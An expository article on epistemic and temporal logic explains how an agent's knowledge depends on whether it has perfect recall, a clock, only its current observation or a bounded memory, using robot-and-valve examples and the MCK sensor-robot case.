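# What an AI agent knows under perfect recall, current observation and bounded memory

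## What it means to say that an agent knows something

Epistemic logic studies statements of the form "the agent knows that φ", where φ stands for any fact. Georg Henrik von Wright raised the idea of such a logic in the early 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on it, *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Philosophers at first argued mainly about which properties knowledge has. Computer scientists later took up the logic for a more practical purpose, to state exactly when a machine has enough information to act. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) ask what a robot must know in order to open a safe, and how it knows whether it knows enough. Halpern and Moses (2000) set out the general framework for such questions in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a paper whose first version appeared in 1984.

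An agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every situation that the agent, given its information, cannot distinguish from the actual one. The logic does not determine how much of the past that information includes.

### Runs, points and local states

Suppose a maintenance robot is standing in a corridor outside a room with a closed door. A pipe in the room has a valve that is either open or shut, and nobody moves the valve.

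An *environment state* describes everything relevant at one moment. Here there are two states, "open" and "shut". In a model of a real plant, a state would also describe messages in transit, broken components and so on. An *observation* is the part of the current state that the agent perceives. Formally, a function O maps each state to an observation. The robot sees the same closed door in both states, so O(open) = O(shut) = "closed door".

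The model also specifies which states can come first and which states can follow which. A *run* is one complete possible history, an infinite sequence of states that starts in a permitted initial state and continues by permitted steps. If a task ends, the system stays in its last state. Moments are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The valve model has two runs, one with the valve always open and one with it always shut. A *point*, written (r, m), is a run r together with a moment m in it.

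An agent's *local state* at a point is all the information it has there. A robot's local state includes the time on the model's clock only if the robot can tell the time. Fagin and colleagues call a set of runs with local states a *system*. They call it an *interpreted system* once the analyst has also specified the points at which basic facts, such as "the valve is shut", are true.

### When K φ is true

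Write K φ for "the agent knows φ". The truth condition is:

The agent knows φ at a point (r, m), written K φ, if and only if φ holds at every point (r′, m′) where the agent has the same local state as at (r, m).

In the corridor, the robot's observations are the same in both runs, so it cannot tell from any record of them, however long, whether the valve is open or shut. K shut is therefore false at every point, even those where the valve is shut, and K open is false at every point too. The robot does know that the valve is open or shut, written K(open or shut), because that is true in both runs.

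Now suppose a lamp above the door is lit exactly while the valve is open. The observation then differs between the two runs, and so does any local state that contains it. In one run the robot knows that the valve is open, and in the other it knows that the valve is shut, though it has never seen the valve. It knows this because the lamp matches the valve in every run of the model.

### Time, and two kinds of requirement

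Requirements on agents concern whole runs, so the language needs a few operators for time:

- X φ, "next": φ holds at (r, m + 1).
- G φ, "always": φ holds at (r, m′) for every m′ from m onwards.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later moment of the run, and φ holds at every moment from now until then.

*Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, by Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, defines "always" in terms of "until". G φ abbreviates ¬(true U ¬φ), which means that ¬φ never comes true. "Always" covers only the present and future, so an analyst who wants a requirement to hold at every time in every run evaluates it at time 0 of each run.

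These operators refer only to a single run, so whether the valve is always shut in a run depends on that run alone. The truth of K φ also depends on the other runs in which the agent's information would have been the same. The order of the two kinds of operator matters too. K X shut means that the robot knows now that the valve will be shut at the next step, while X K shut means that it will know at the next step that the valve is shut. A forgetful robot can satisfy the first formula without satisfying the second.

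Suppose the robot's job is to cut the pipe, which is safe only if the valve is shut. Let a stand for "the robot cuts". Two requirements seem natural.

The *know-before-acting requirement* is G(a → K shut): whenever the robot cuts, it knows that the valve is shut.

The *act-when-known requirement* is G(K shut → a): whenever the robot knows that the valve is shut, it cuts.

A robot violates the first requirement if it cuts without the information it needs, and the second if it has that information but doesn't cut. A robot that never cuts anything therefore meets the first requirement, and one that never gets any information about the valve meets the second whatever it does.

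For most machines, the K in the first formula demands no more caution than the plain safety rule G(a → shut) already does. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives the example of a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with a sufficient balance. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine has lost contact with the bank and turns her away. The bank's rule concerns only her account, but the machine cannot be sure of obeying it unless it pays only when it knows that her credit is good.

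Moses proves this in general, under the name "knowledge of preconditions". Suppose that the agent's local state settles whether it does a, so that it behaves alike at any two points with the same local state. Suppose also that φ is true at every point of the system where the agent does a. Then K φ is true at all those points too. For if the agent did a somewhere without knowing φ, there would be another point with the same local state at which φ is false; the agent would do a there as well, and that contradicts the second supposition. So for an agent of this kind, G(a → φ) holds in every run exactly when G(a → K φ) does. (Moses notes that protocols which leave some of the agent's choices open need a variant of the theorem.)

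The K in the act-when-known requirement weakens the demand. If the cash machine had to pay every customer with good credit, it would have broken the rule by refusing Alice. It would not have broken a rule to pay every customer whom it *knows* to have good credit, and a machine with an unreliable connection can follow that rule.

### What follows from the definition

Knowledge in this sense is always true. K φ implies φ because every point has the same local state as itself. If the lamp above the door can fail, a robot that sees a dark lamp does not know whether the valve is shut. Belief can be false, so a logic of belief needs a different relation between points. K φ guarantees φ only at points in the model. If the designer leaves out a fault that occurs in the plant, K shut can hold in the model while the real valve is open.

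The agent also knows what it knows and what it does not know. Formally, K φ implies K K φ, and ¬K φ implies K ¬K φ. Both hold because whether K φ is true depends only on the agent's local state.

A less comfortable consequence of this definition is *logical omniscience*. If φ is true at every point where the agent has its present local state, and ψ follows from φ, then ψ is also true at all those points, so the agent knows ψ. A robot that reads a three-hundred-digit number off a metal plate therefore "knows" the number's prime factors. Fagin and colleagues admit that nobody can hope to build such a robot, and they devote a later chapter of their book to notions of knowledge without this property. They defend the definition as an external one, in which the analyst ascribes knowledge to the agent, and the agent does not have to compute what it knows or be able to answer questions about it.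 In Moses's example, even the switch of a bed lamp knows, when it is off, that the lamp is not lit. This usage is odd, but engineers usually mean the same thing when they say that one process "doesn't know yet" that another has failed. They mean that the first process could have received the same information if the second were still running.

K φ describes what the agent could conclude from its information if reasoning took no time or effort. Violating the know-before-acting requirement is therefore serious, because no amount of reasoning could have ruled out an open valve from the information the robot had. Meeting the requirement shows less, since the robot may have cut for a silly reason at a moment when its information happened to suffice. Omniscience is a harsh assumption for the act-when-known requirement, because the robot has to act as soon as its information settles the question,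 even if working out the answer would take a thousand years. Moses accordingly says that the designer must both get the necessary information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has it.

What an agent knows also depends on which runs the model includes. Suppose the model of the lamp above the door gains a run in which the valve is open and the bulb has burnt out. The robot now sees a dark lamp in two runs, and the valve is shut in only one of them. K shut was true throughout the shut run and is now false there, although nothing in that run has changed. K open is still true in the run with the working lamp, because the lamp is never lit in the new run. In general, adding runs can never give the agent new knowledge about the valve or any other plain fact, but it can take such knowledge away. The only exception is knowledge about ignorance. With the third run in the model, the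 robot in front of a dark lamp now knows that it does not know whether the valve is shut.

The same run can therefore belong to two systems, and an agent may know a fact in one but not in the other. Moses describes a run in which Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. Alice knows at time 2 that Bob has the message if messages in the system always arrive in one step, but not if they can get lost, even though this one arrived.

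What an agent knows also depends on the agents' own rules of behaviour, because these help determine which runs are possible. In another of Moses's examples, four agents in a network each start with a number, and Agent 1 has to print the largest. Agent 1 holds 75 and receives the message that Agent 2's number is 100. This message is enough for Agent 1 to know that 100 is the maximum if the numbers travel along a line towards it and every agent passes on only the larger of its own number and the one it received. If Agent 1 cannot rule out a fifth agent, even all four numbers are not enough. Agent 1 can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose that messages take one step, that agents forward a number only if it is larger than every number they have sent before, and that Agent 1 has a clock and knows that no agent is more than three steps away. Then Agent 1 does not know the maximum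 when the message arrives at time 1, but it does know by time 3 if it has heard nothing more.

Fagin and colleagues say that the system's designer or the person who analyses it decides which runs are in the set, and they regard finding a good representation as more of an art than a science.

### The choice that the definition leaves open

The truth condition of K φ refers to the agent's local state but does not restrict what that state contains. Fagin and colleagues assume only that it comprises all the information to which the agent has access. A poker player's local state might include his cards, the bets so far and what he has gathered about his opponents' habits. Fagin and colleagues even ask whether it should include his unhappy childhood. The same question arises for simple machines. In one of their standard examples, a sender repeats a single bit over an unreliable line until it gets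 an acknowledgement. The receiver's local state could include how often the bit has arrived, but they leave this out because their analysis doesn't need it. They give the receiver just three possible local states, one for "nothing received yet" and one for each value of the bit.

Moses allows the local state to be the full contents of the agent's memory or the complete sequence of events it has observed, depending on the application. His rule of thumb is that the local state should consist of the information the agent may use in deciding what to do. This choice matters because, as Fagin, Halpern and Vardi showed in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), the properties of knowledge depend, often subtly, on the assumptions one makes about the system.

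Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, start from the possible histories of the environment and then attach a local state to each point by a rule they call a *view*. The view determines whether the agent remembers every observation so far, only the current one, or something else. Changing the view affects only K, while the histories and the truth conditions for "next", "always" and "until" stay the same. A safety rule such as G(a → shut) therefore has a single truth value in a given run, but G(a → K shut) may be true under one view and false under another.

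A small change to the valve story produces this. At time 0 the door is open and the robot sees the valve; from time 1 onwards the door is closed. At time 1 the robot cuts the pipe if it saw a shut valve, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the local state includes the earlier look, K shut holds when the robot cuts the pipe, and the robot meets the know-before-acting requirement. If the local state is only what the robot sees at that moment, a closed door, then the two runs are indistinguishable at time 1, K shut is false and the robot violates the requirement, although it behaves the same way. Moses's theorem does not apply to this second model, because the robot's action depends on the earlier look, which the local state leaves out. By his rule of thumb, it is the wrong model of this robot. It would be the right model of a robot that retained nothing, but such a robot could not have cut the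 pipe in one run and left it alone in the other.

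## Knowledge from the current observation, the clock or the full history

A view could assign local states to points in any way, but the literature on knowledge and time repeatedly uses a few standard views. Engelhardt and colleagues define three, which differ in how much of the agent's sequence of observations the local state includes. The notation r(m) means the environment state of run r at time m.

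- On the *observational view*, the local state at (r, m) is the current observation alone, O(r(m)).
- On the *clock view*, it is the current observation together with the time, (m, O(r(m))).
- On the *perfect recall view*, it is the full sequence of observations so far, O(r(0)), O(r(1)), …, O(r(m)).

Suppose that a timer in the room behind the closed door keeps the valve shut at times 0 to 4 and open from time 5 on. The robot in the corridor sees the same closed door at every moment. On the observational view, its local state is the same at all points, so it never knows whether the valve is open or shut. On the clock view, it knows at time 3 that the valve is shut and at time 7 that it is open. Perfect recall gives it the same knowledge without a separate clock, because it can count its observations and work out that the time is 3 when it has seen the closed door four times.

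Each view in the list is finer than the one above it, meaning that it separates every pair of points that the coarser view separates, and possibly more. To check this, take two points with the same sequence of observations. The sequences have the same length, so the points have the same time, and they end in the same entry, so the current observations agree. The points therefore have the same clock local state. Any two points with the same clock local state also have the same current observation. With a finer view, the agent has the same points or fewer that it can't distinguish from the actual one, so it knows at least as many plain facts (facts stated without K) as before.

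Engelhardt and colleagues call a view *synchronous* if points with the same local state always have the same time. The clock and perfect recall views are synchronous, but the observational view is not. An agent with only its current observation has to allow for every moment, in any run, at which it would have observed the same thing.

Engelhardt and colleagues consider perfect recall the most appropriate choice for security analyses and for deriving protocols that make the best use of information, and they regard the other two views as closer to actual implementations. Perfect recall suits security analyses because an eavesdropper may keep a log of everything it intercepts. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, also interpret K under perfect recall. They use it to state when a rejected job applicant knows which other application would have brought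 an offer. In their model of a hiring process, the applicant can know this if the recruiter's preferences become visible after the decision, but not if they stay hidden.

### Memory without a clock

An agent may remember everything it has seen and still not know how long it looked at each thing. Huang and van der Meyden, in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, describe this with a fourth view, *asynchronous perfect recall*. Its local state is the sequence of observations with every block of identical consecutive observations cut down to a single copy. The agent notices that time has passed only when its observation changes. If the agent has observed x, x, y, y, x, x, x at times 0 to 6, the four views give it these local states:

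| View | Local state at time 6 |
|---|---|
| Observational | x |
| Clock | (6, x) |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | x, y, x |
| Perfect recall | x, x, y, y, x, x, x |

Asynchronous perfect recall is finer than the observational view and coarser than perfect recall, but it is neither finer nor coarser than the clock view. In the story with the timer, the robot's record is the single entry "closed door" at every moment, so it never knows anything about the valve, while a robot with a clock always does. In the earlier story, where the robot sees the valve before the door closes, asynchronous perfect recall gives it more knowledge than a clock. Its record still contains that observation after the door closes, whereas its clock local state is then "time 1, closed door" in both runs.

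Perfect recall can also be defined as a property of a system, without reference to observations. In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi (2018) say that an agent has perfect recall if, at any two points where it has the same local state, it has gone through the same sequence of local states, ignoring repetitions. So any run the agent now considers possible is one it has considered possible throughout the past. Both recall views in the table satisfy this definition. Halpern and colleagues also point out that such an agent generally needs an unbounded number of local states, because it may have infinitely many histories.

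All four views use observations, which depend only on the environment state. The "full history" is therefore the history of what the agent has observed, and it includes the agent's own actions only if they leave a visible trace. If a robot picks a branch at random at a fork and the two corridors look alike, it doesn't know which way it went, even with perfect recall. For the robot to remember its choice, the modeller has to store the last action in the environment state and include it in the observation. This isn't necessary if the robot's rule prescribes a single action for every sequence of observations, because its actions can then be worked out from what it observed.

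### Computing knowledge step by step

Perfect recall seems to demand comparisons between longer and longer histories. For knowledge of the current state there is a shorter way, which keeps track of the agent's *information set*, the set of current environment states compatible with its local state. Barrière, Maubert and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic*, give the rule for updating it. In the simplest case, where the agent's way of observing never changes, the procedure is:

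1. Take the possible initial states and keep those that fit the first observation.
2. When the system takes a step, replace each state in the set by all the states that can follow it.
3. Discard the states that contradict the new observation, and go back to step 2 for the next moment.

Written as a formula, with I(m) for the information set at time m and s → t for "t can follow s":

I(m + 1) = { t : s → t for some s in I(m), and O(t) is the observation at time m + 1 }

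The agent knows a fact about the current state exactly when the fact is true in every member of the set.

The procedure is correct because a state t belongs in the new set exactly when some possible history matches the agent's record and ends in t. Without its last state, such a history matches the old record and ends in a member of the old set. Conversely, any such shorter history can continue to t if t can follow its last state. Once the agent has removed the states that contradict its earlier observations, it can discard those observations and keep only the set.

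Barrière and colleagues illustrate the effect with a user who tries to find out a secret. At time 1, her security clearance lets her exclude one of three possible states. At time 2, three states fit her current observation, but one of them can only follow the state she excluded, so she rules it out too, leaving two. She then changes to another clearance, which lets her exclude one of these two, and the remaining state reveals the secret. She would never have learned it if she had kept either clearance throughout.

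On the clock view, the discarding in step 3 has no lasting effect. Huang and van der Meyden explain that one first computes the set of all states possible at time m, whatever the agent has observed, and then keeps only those that match the current observation. On the observational view, the starting set is larger because it contains every state that can occur at any time. Asynchronous perfect recall needs an extra operation after each change of observation to add all the states that the system can reach while the observation stays the same.

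Such information sets are enough for a single agent. To represent what one agent knows about another's knowledge, Barrière and colleagues need nested structures that also record what the other agent may consider possible. Some models exclude certain infinite runs, such as those in which a machine stands idle forever. These models must then also exclude any state from which no permitted run continues.

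### The robot with an inaccurate sensor

Gammie and van der Meyden (2004), in *MCK*, use a small example to show how much the choice of view matters. MCK is a *model checker*, a program that checks whether a formula holds in every run of a model. According to the program's web page (University of New South Wales, *MCK*), the example comes from *Reasoning About Knowledge* and is a discrete version of one by Brafman and colleagues.

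A robot moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 7 and should halt in the goal region, positions 2, 3 and 4. It starts at position 0 with a sensor reading of 0. At each step it moves one position forward, and the sensor then gives a new reading, which is either the true position or off by one. The robot observes only this reading. Its rule is to halt as soon as the reading is 3 or more. Halting takes effect before the next move, and the robot then stays where it is while the sensor keeps giving new readings.

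A robot that has not yet halted can be in the following situations:

| Time | Position | Possible readings | Does the robot halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | only if it reads 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | if it reads 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | yes |

No run takes the robot past position 4. Gammie and van der Meyden want to verify that its rule is the best possible one for what it can observe. Let *region* stand for "the position is 2, 3 or 4". Their claim is:

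G(reading ≥ 3 ↔ K region)

In words, the sensor reads at least 3 exactly when the robot knows that it is in the goal region.

The claim is true on the observational view. If the reading is 3 or more, the position is at least 2, because the sensor is off by at most one. The position is at most 4 in every run, so the robot knows that it is in the region. If the reading is 0, 1 or 2, the robot does not know this, because each of these readings can also occur at position 1. MCK confirms the result.

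This knowledge depends on the halting rule as well as the sensor. UNSW's *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014) compares the rule with a naive one, under which the robot halts only if the reading is exactly 3. The naive rule never stops the robot outside the region, but a robot that reads 2 at position 2, then 4 and then 5 passes through without halting. Position 5 is then possible at a reading of 4, so the robot no longer knows at that reading that it is in the region. A delay in halting causes a similar problem. The manual gives a faulty program that detects the reading of 3 at position 4 but sends the halt signal one step later, at position 5.

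The claim also depends on the robot being unable to see whether it has halted. If it could see this, a robot that had halted at position 2 and then got a reading of 1 would know that it was in the region, because it halts only there. The claim would then be false even on the observational view.

### What the clock reveals

On the perfect recall view, MCK finds that the claim fails at time 2. Gammie and van der Meyden explain that the robot moves so regularly that it can work out its position from the number of observations it has made. This explanation doesn't depend on the readings, so the claim should also fail on the clock view. The table confirms this, since at time 2 the robot is at position 2 in every run. Its clock local state includes the time, so the robot knows that it is in the region whether the reading is 1, 2 or 3. In the runs where the reading is 1 or 2, K region is true but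 the reading is below 3, so the claim is false. No run has the robot outside the region from time 2 onwards, so a robot with a clock no longer needs the sensor to know that it is in the region.

The implication K region → reading ≥ 3 is the half of the "exactly when" that fails. If the test "reading ≥ 3" stands for the decision to halt, this is an act-when-known requirement. The other half, reading ≥ 3 → K region, is a know-before-acting requirement. It remains true because the robot knows at least as much about its position on a finer view. A robot with a clock could halt at time 2 in every run, but Gammie and van der Meyden's rule makes it go on to position 3 or 4 in some runs. It then halts later than its knowledge allows, which does no harm here because it still stops in the region.

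Under asynchronous perfect recall, whether the robot knows at time 2 that it is in the region depends on its readings. After the readings 0, 1, 2 the robot has three entries in its record, so at least two steps have passed and it must have reached position 2. It knows that it is in the region although the reading is 2, so the claim fails. After the readings 0, 1, 1 the record is 0, 1. The robot could also have had this record at time 1 at position 1, so it does not know at time 2 that it has arrived.

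### The robot that may stand still

The clock revealed the robot's position because the robot moved at every step. Gammie and van der Meyden therefore consider a variant in which a robot that hasn't halted either moves forward or stays where it is, and can't control which. A fairness condition excludes runs in which it stays put forever without halting. Using MCK on this variant, they find that the claim holds at time 2 on the perfect recall view but still fails at time 3.

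The readings 0, 2, 3, 2 at times 0 to 3 show why. UNSW's manual prints the script of the variant, in which the sensor never reads below 0, so at position 0 the reading is 0 or 1. The positions that each view leaves open are:

| Time | Reading | Observational | Clock | Asynchronous perfect recall | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
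| 2 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |

The last column follows from the update rule. From position 0 the robot can stay or move to position 1, and a reading of 2 rules out position 0, so the robot must be at position 1. From there it can stay or move to position 2, and a reading of 3 rules out position 1, so it must be at position 2. The robot halts at this reading, so it is still at position 2 at time 3, which is compatible with the reading of 2.

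The clock view and perfect recall agree in this run up to time 2 but differ at time 3. A robot that has only the clock and the reading of 2 must allow that it may have been standing at position 1 since time 1 and has never halted. It therefore does not know that it is in the region, and the claim requires this lack of knowledge when the reading is below 3. A robot with perfect recall remembers the reading of 3, which it could not have got at position 1. It knows where it is even though the current reading is 2, so the claim fails. The asynchronous robot knows its position less precisely because it has no clock, and it may have spent longer on the readings of 2 and reached position 3. But positions 2 and 3 are both in the region, so the claim fails on that view too.

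In this variant, the clock view does not break the claim at time 3 or any later time. At every time from 1 on, the robot is at position 1 in some run, where it can get a reading of 0, 1 or 2. If it has only a clock and one of these readings, it therefore cannot exclude that position.

K region → reading ≥ 3 is again the half that fails, but this time the failure has no practical consequence. Suppose every reading so far has been below 3. From time 1 on, the whole record is compatible with a robot that moved to position 1 at the first step and has stood there ever since. So even with perfect recall, the robot cannot know that it has reached the region before its first reading of 3 or more. It halts at that reading, which is as early as it could. The implication fails only afterwards, when a stationary robot gets a low reading and still remembers the high one. UNSW's manual calls the halting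 rule a sound and complete solution, which is correct for this variant even if the robot remembers everything.

The formula of Gammie and van der Meyden does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure, because it compares knowledge with a sensor reading and takes no account of whether the robot has already stopped. A better test of whether the rule wastes information is this one:

G((K region and the robot has not halted) → reading ≥ 3)

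Under perfect recall, this is true in the variant but false in the original model, where the robot can keep rolling from position 2 even though it knows it has arrived.

### The axiom of perfect recall

When the robot in the variant reads 3 at time 2, it knows that it will be in the region at the next step, because it is about to halt there. At time 3, with perfect recall, it knows that it is in the region. This is an instance of a general law, which Halpern and colleagues list as axiom KT2:

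K X φ → X K φ

Under synchronous perfect recall, if the agent knows now that φ will hold at the next step, then at the next step it will know that φ holds. Suppose K X φ is true at (r, m), and take any point at which the agent has the same local state as at (r, m + 1). The agent's records at these two points are equally long, so the chosen point is (r′, m + 1) for some run r′. Removing the last observation from both records leaves them identical, so the agent cannot distinguish (r′, m) from (r, m). Since it knows X φ at (r, m), X φ is true at (r′, m), and therefore φ is true at (r′, m + 1). So φ is true at every point the agent cannot distinguish from (r, m + 1), which means K φ is true at (r, m + 1).

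The step that deletes the last observation has no counterpart on the observational view, and a reading of 3 followed by a reading of 2 gives a counterexample. At every point with a reading of 3, the robot is at position 2, 3 or 4 and either halts now or has halted before, so K X region is true. The next reading is 2, which the robot could also have got at position 1, so K region is false. Adding a clock does not prevent this, because at time 2 the robot knows that it will be in the region at time 3, but at time 3 it no longer knows that it is there.

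Under KT2, if an agent with perfect recall knows that something will be true at the next step, it will still know it when that step arrives. The agent can lose other knowledge without forgetting anything. For example, if someone might push the robot along the corridor, the robot can know at one moment that it is in the region and not know this at the next. The converse, X K φ → K X φ, would mean that the agent already knows everything it will find out at the next step. Halpern and colleagues use it to describe synchronous agents that never learn.

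Halpern and colleagues prove that synchronous perfect recall requires only one axiom about the interaction of knowledge and time, KT2. Together with the usual axioms for knowledge and for time, KT2 is enough to derive every formula that is true in all systems with synchronous perfect recall. Synchrony by itself adds no axiom, because the language cannot express it.

Without a clock, KT2 fails even for an agent that remembers every change. Suppose that in the only possible run, a lamp is green at time 0 and red from time 1 on, and the valve is shut at times 0 and 1 and open from time 2 on. At time 0 the robot's record is "green", which it has at no other time, so it knows that the valve will be shut at the next step. Its record is "green, red" both at time 1, when the valve is shut, and at time 2, when the valve is open, so at time 1 it does not know that the valve is shut.

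Under both kinds of perfect recall, the agent does keep its knowledge about the whole future. Both validate K G φ → G K φ, which means that if the agent knows that φ will always hold, then it will always know that φ holds. Van der Meyden showed that perfect recall without a clock requires a stronger and more complicated axiom, contrary to an earlier conjecture that adding this law was enough. In the variant, the robot knows from its first reading of 3 or more that it will be in the region forever. With either kind of recall, it never stops knowing this, and every later reading below 3 violates the claim.

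## Knowledge from a limited memory

Perfect recall takes more storage as a run goes on, but a real machine has a fixed amount. An agent with little storage can keep its latest observations and drop the rest, or it can keep something it has worked out from its observations, such as whether an alarm has ever sounded.

### Keeping the latest observations

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu (2020), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall*, study agents that remember a fixed number of recent observations. They offer this as an approximation to perfect recall, which is very expensive to check. On the *window of k*, the local state at (r, m) is the current observation and the k observations before it:

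O(r(m − k)), …, O(r(m − 1)), O(r(m))

The agent in the earlier example has observed x, x, y, y, x, x, x at times 0 to 6. At time 6 its local state is x, x, x with a window of 2, and y, y, x, x, x with a window of 4.

Belardinelli and colleagues are inconsistent about how many observations a window contains. Their defining formula compares the current observation and k earlier ones, which makes k + 1 entries, but their explanation of it mentions only the last k. The formula is the better guide because it agrees with a later proof, in which an agent with bound k holds k + 1 observations, and with their statement that k = 0 gives the observational view.

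Before time k there are fewer than k earlier observations, so the formula refers to an entry that doesn't exist. The natural fix is to let the window contain every observation so far until it is full. With a window of 5, an agent at time 2 has three observations and can tell the time from their number. From time 5 on the window is full, and the agent can tell from its length only that the time is at least 5.

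A longer window is finer than a shorter one because deleting the longer window's oldest entries gives the shorter one. Perfect recall is finer than every window for the same reason.

In the framework of Belardinelli and colleagues, the window limits not only knowledge but also the agents' rules of behaviour, the steps the system can take and even the truth of basic facts, all of which depend only on what the windows contain. In one of their examples, two trains share a tunnel, and a train that has waited three steps for a green light gives up its request. The truth of "this train has waited three steps" depends on the window's contents, so it can come true with a window of 5 but is false everywhere with a very short one. The claim that a train may wait three steps and later enter the tunnel can therefore be true with one window and false with another, although it contains no K. In the definitions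 used here, a change of view affects only K, so if a train's waiting time matters to its behaviour, the modeller has to put it in the environment state.

### Choosing what to keep

In a window, only the age of an observation determines whether the agent still has it. Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, instead gives the players of a game a finite memory and lets them decide what to store in it. Such a memory consists of a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting memory q₀, and a *memory map* μ. The map turns the old memory state and the new observation into the new memory state. If q(m) is the memory state at time m, then:

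q(0) = μ(q₀, O(r(0))) and q(m + 1) = μ(q(m), O(r(m + 1)))

The agent's local state at (r, m) is q(m). Vester's players act on the latest observation and the memory they had just before it. This also fits the definition if there are finitely many observations, because each such pair can then serve as a memory state.

A window is a special case. The memory states are all sequences of at most k + 1 observations, and the starting memory is the empty sequence. The map adds the new observation at the end and deletes the oldest entry if the sequence now has k + 2 entries. With two possible observations and k = 2, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 memory states.

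Some other memory maps can preserve knowledge that every window eventually loses, and can do so with far fewer states. The robot that sees the valve at time 0 and a closed door from time 1 on can use a memory map that stores the first observation and ignores all later ones. This map needs only two states besides the starting memory, "saw it shut" and "saw it open". Since nobody moves the valve, the robot always knows its position. With a window of k, however large k is, the robot knows the position only up to time k. At time k + 1 the window contains only closed doors in both runs, so the robot no longer knows the position.

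The same thing happens in fault diagnosis, where an outside observer has to work out whether a hidden fault has occurred. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, describe a system that gives a visible signal at every step, except that a fault suppresses the signal for one step. When the signal is missing, the observer knows that a fault has occurred. They point out that the observer keeps this knowledge under perfect recall but would lose it without memory as soon as the signal returned. With a window of k, the observer would keep the knowledge for k more steps. A single bit recording whether the signal has ever been missing is enough to keep it permanently.

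If an agent has twenty memory states and twenty-one different observation histories are possible, at least two of those histories lead to the same memory state. A finite memory therefore cannot replace a clock that runs forever. It can only count up to a fixed number or count in cycles, as a watch does.

### Why the views do not form a single ladder

The clock view is finer than the observational view, and perfect recall is finer than the clock view. Some windows and memory maps do not fit into this order, as two of the earlier stories show. In the timer story, the robot sees a closed door throughout, while a timer opens the valve at time 5. In the other story, it sees the valve at time 0 and only a closed door afterwards. The table shows which points each view separates.

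| Pair of points | Clock | Window of 2 | Memory of the first observation | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer story, time 3 and time 7 | yes | no | no | yes |
| One early look, valve shut and valve open, both at time 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One early look, valve shut and valve open, both at time 9 | no | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows show that neither the clock view nor the window is finer than the other. In the timer story, a robot with a clock knows when the valve is open, but a robot with a window does not. After the early look, the robot with a window knows and the robot with a clock does not, as long as the look is still in the window. An agent could have both, which would give it a finer view than either alone.

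A memory map need not be finer than the observational view. The memory in the table contains only the first observation, so the robot has the same local state at time 1 as at time 0, although it was looking at the valve at time 0 and is looking at a door at time 1. A designer who wants the agent to know at least what it currently sees must include the current observation in the memory state.

### Memory as part of the environment

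Each of these views corresponds to the observational view of another system, which Engelhardt and colleagues construct from the original. The new system's states are the points (r, m) of the original, and its initial states are the points (r, 0). The only step from (r, m) leads to (r, m + 1). A basic fact is true at (r, m) in the new system exactly when it is true there in the original. In state (r, m), the agent observes the local state that the chosen view assigns to that point.

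Engelhardt and colleagues' lemma is that a formula is true at a point of the original system under the chosen view exactly when it is true at the corresponding point of the new system under the observational view. The proof goes through the formula from its smallest parts outwards:

- For basic facts, the claim holds by construction, and "not" and "and" preserve it.
- For X, G and U, it holds because each run of the new system passes through the points of one original run in order.
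- For K φ, it holds because two points give the agent the same observation in the new system exactly when they gave it the same local state in the old one.

The new system is infinite even if the old one has only two states. For a finite memory, a smaller system is enough. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a memory state. Whenever t can follow s, (t, μ(q, O(t))) can follow (s, q). The agent observes only the memory state. Since μ determines every memory state from the observations, each original run corresponds to exactly one run of pairs, and the same proof works. With n environment states and ten memory states, there are at most 10n pairs.

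Whether an agent counts as memoryless depends on where the modeller draws the line between the agent and its environment. For example, a robot that writes notes on a pad and rereads the whole pad at every step has only a current observation if the modeller treats the pad as part of the environment state.

### How much memory one agent needs

The record of an agent with perfect recall keeps growing, but the agent needs only its information set to know everything the record implies about the present state. The rule for updating information sets is a memory map, because it computes the new set from the old set and the new observation. The agent begins in a special starting memory, and the map takes it from there to the set of initial states that fit the first observation. An information set always contains the actual state, so it is never empty, and a system with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1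 information sets. Any system with finitely many states therefore needs only finitely many memory states.

An agent with this memory knows as much about the present state as it would under perfect recall. Suppose its memory state is a set P. At every point where the agent has this memory state, the actual state is a member of P. Conversely, every member of P is the actual state at some point where the agent has the same record, and therefore the same P. So the agent knows a fact about the present state exactly when the fact is true in every member of P, which is also the condition under perfect recall. Barrière and colleagues prove the equivalence for formulas about the future as well, since what can happen next depends only on the current state.

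Different records can lead to the same information set, so information sets generally give a coarser view than perfect recall. An agent can therefore remember less and still know as much about the present.

For a small example, suppose that someone may turn the valve behind the closed door at any step. Whenever this happens, the lamp above the door is lit for that one step. The robot sees only the lamp. There are four states, which combine a shut or open valve with a dark or lit lamp, and every run starts in the state shut-dark. The information set changes like this:

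| Current information set | Next set if the lamp is dark | Next set if the lamp is lit |
|---|---|---|
| {shut-dark} | {shut-dark} | {open-lit} |
| {open-lit} | {open-dark} | {shut-lit} |
| {open-dark} | {open-dark} | {shut-lit} |
| {shut-lit} | {shut-dark} | {open-lit} |

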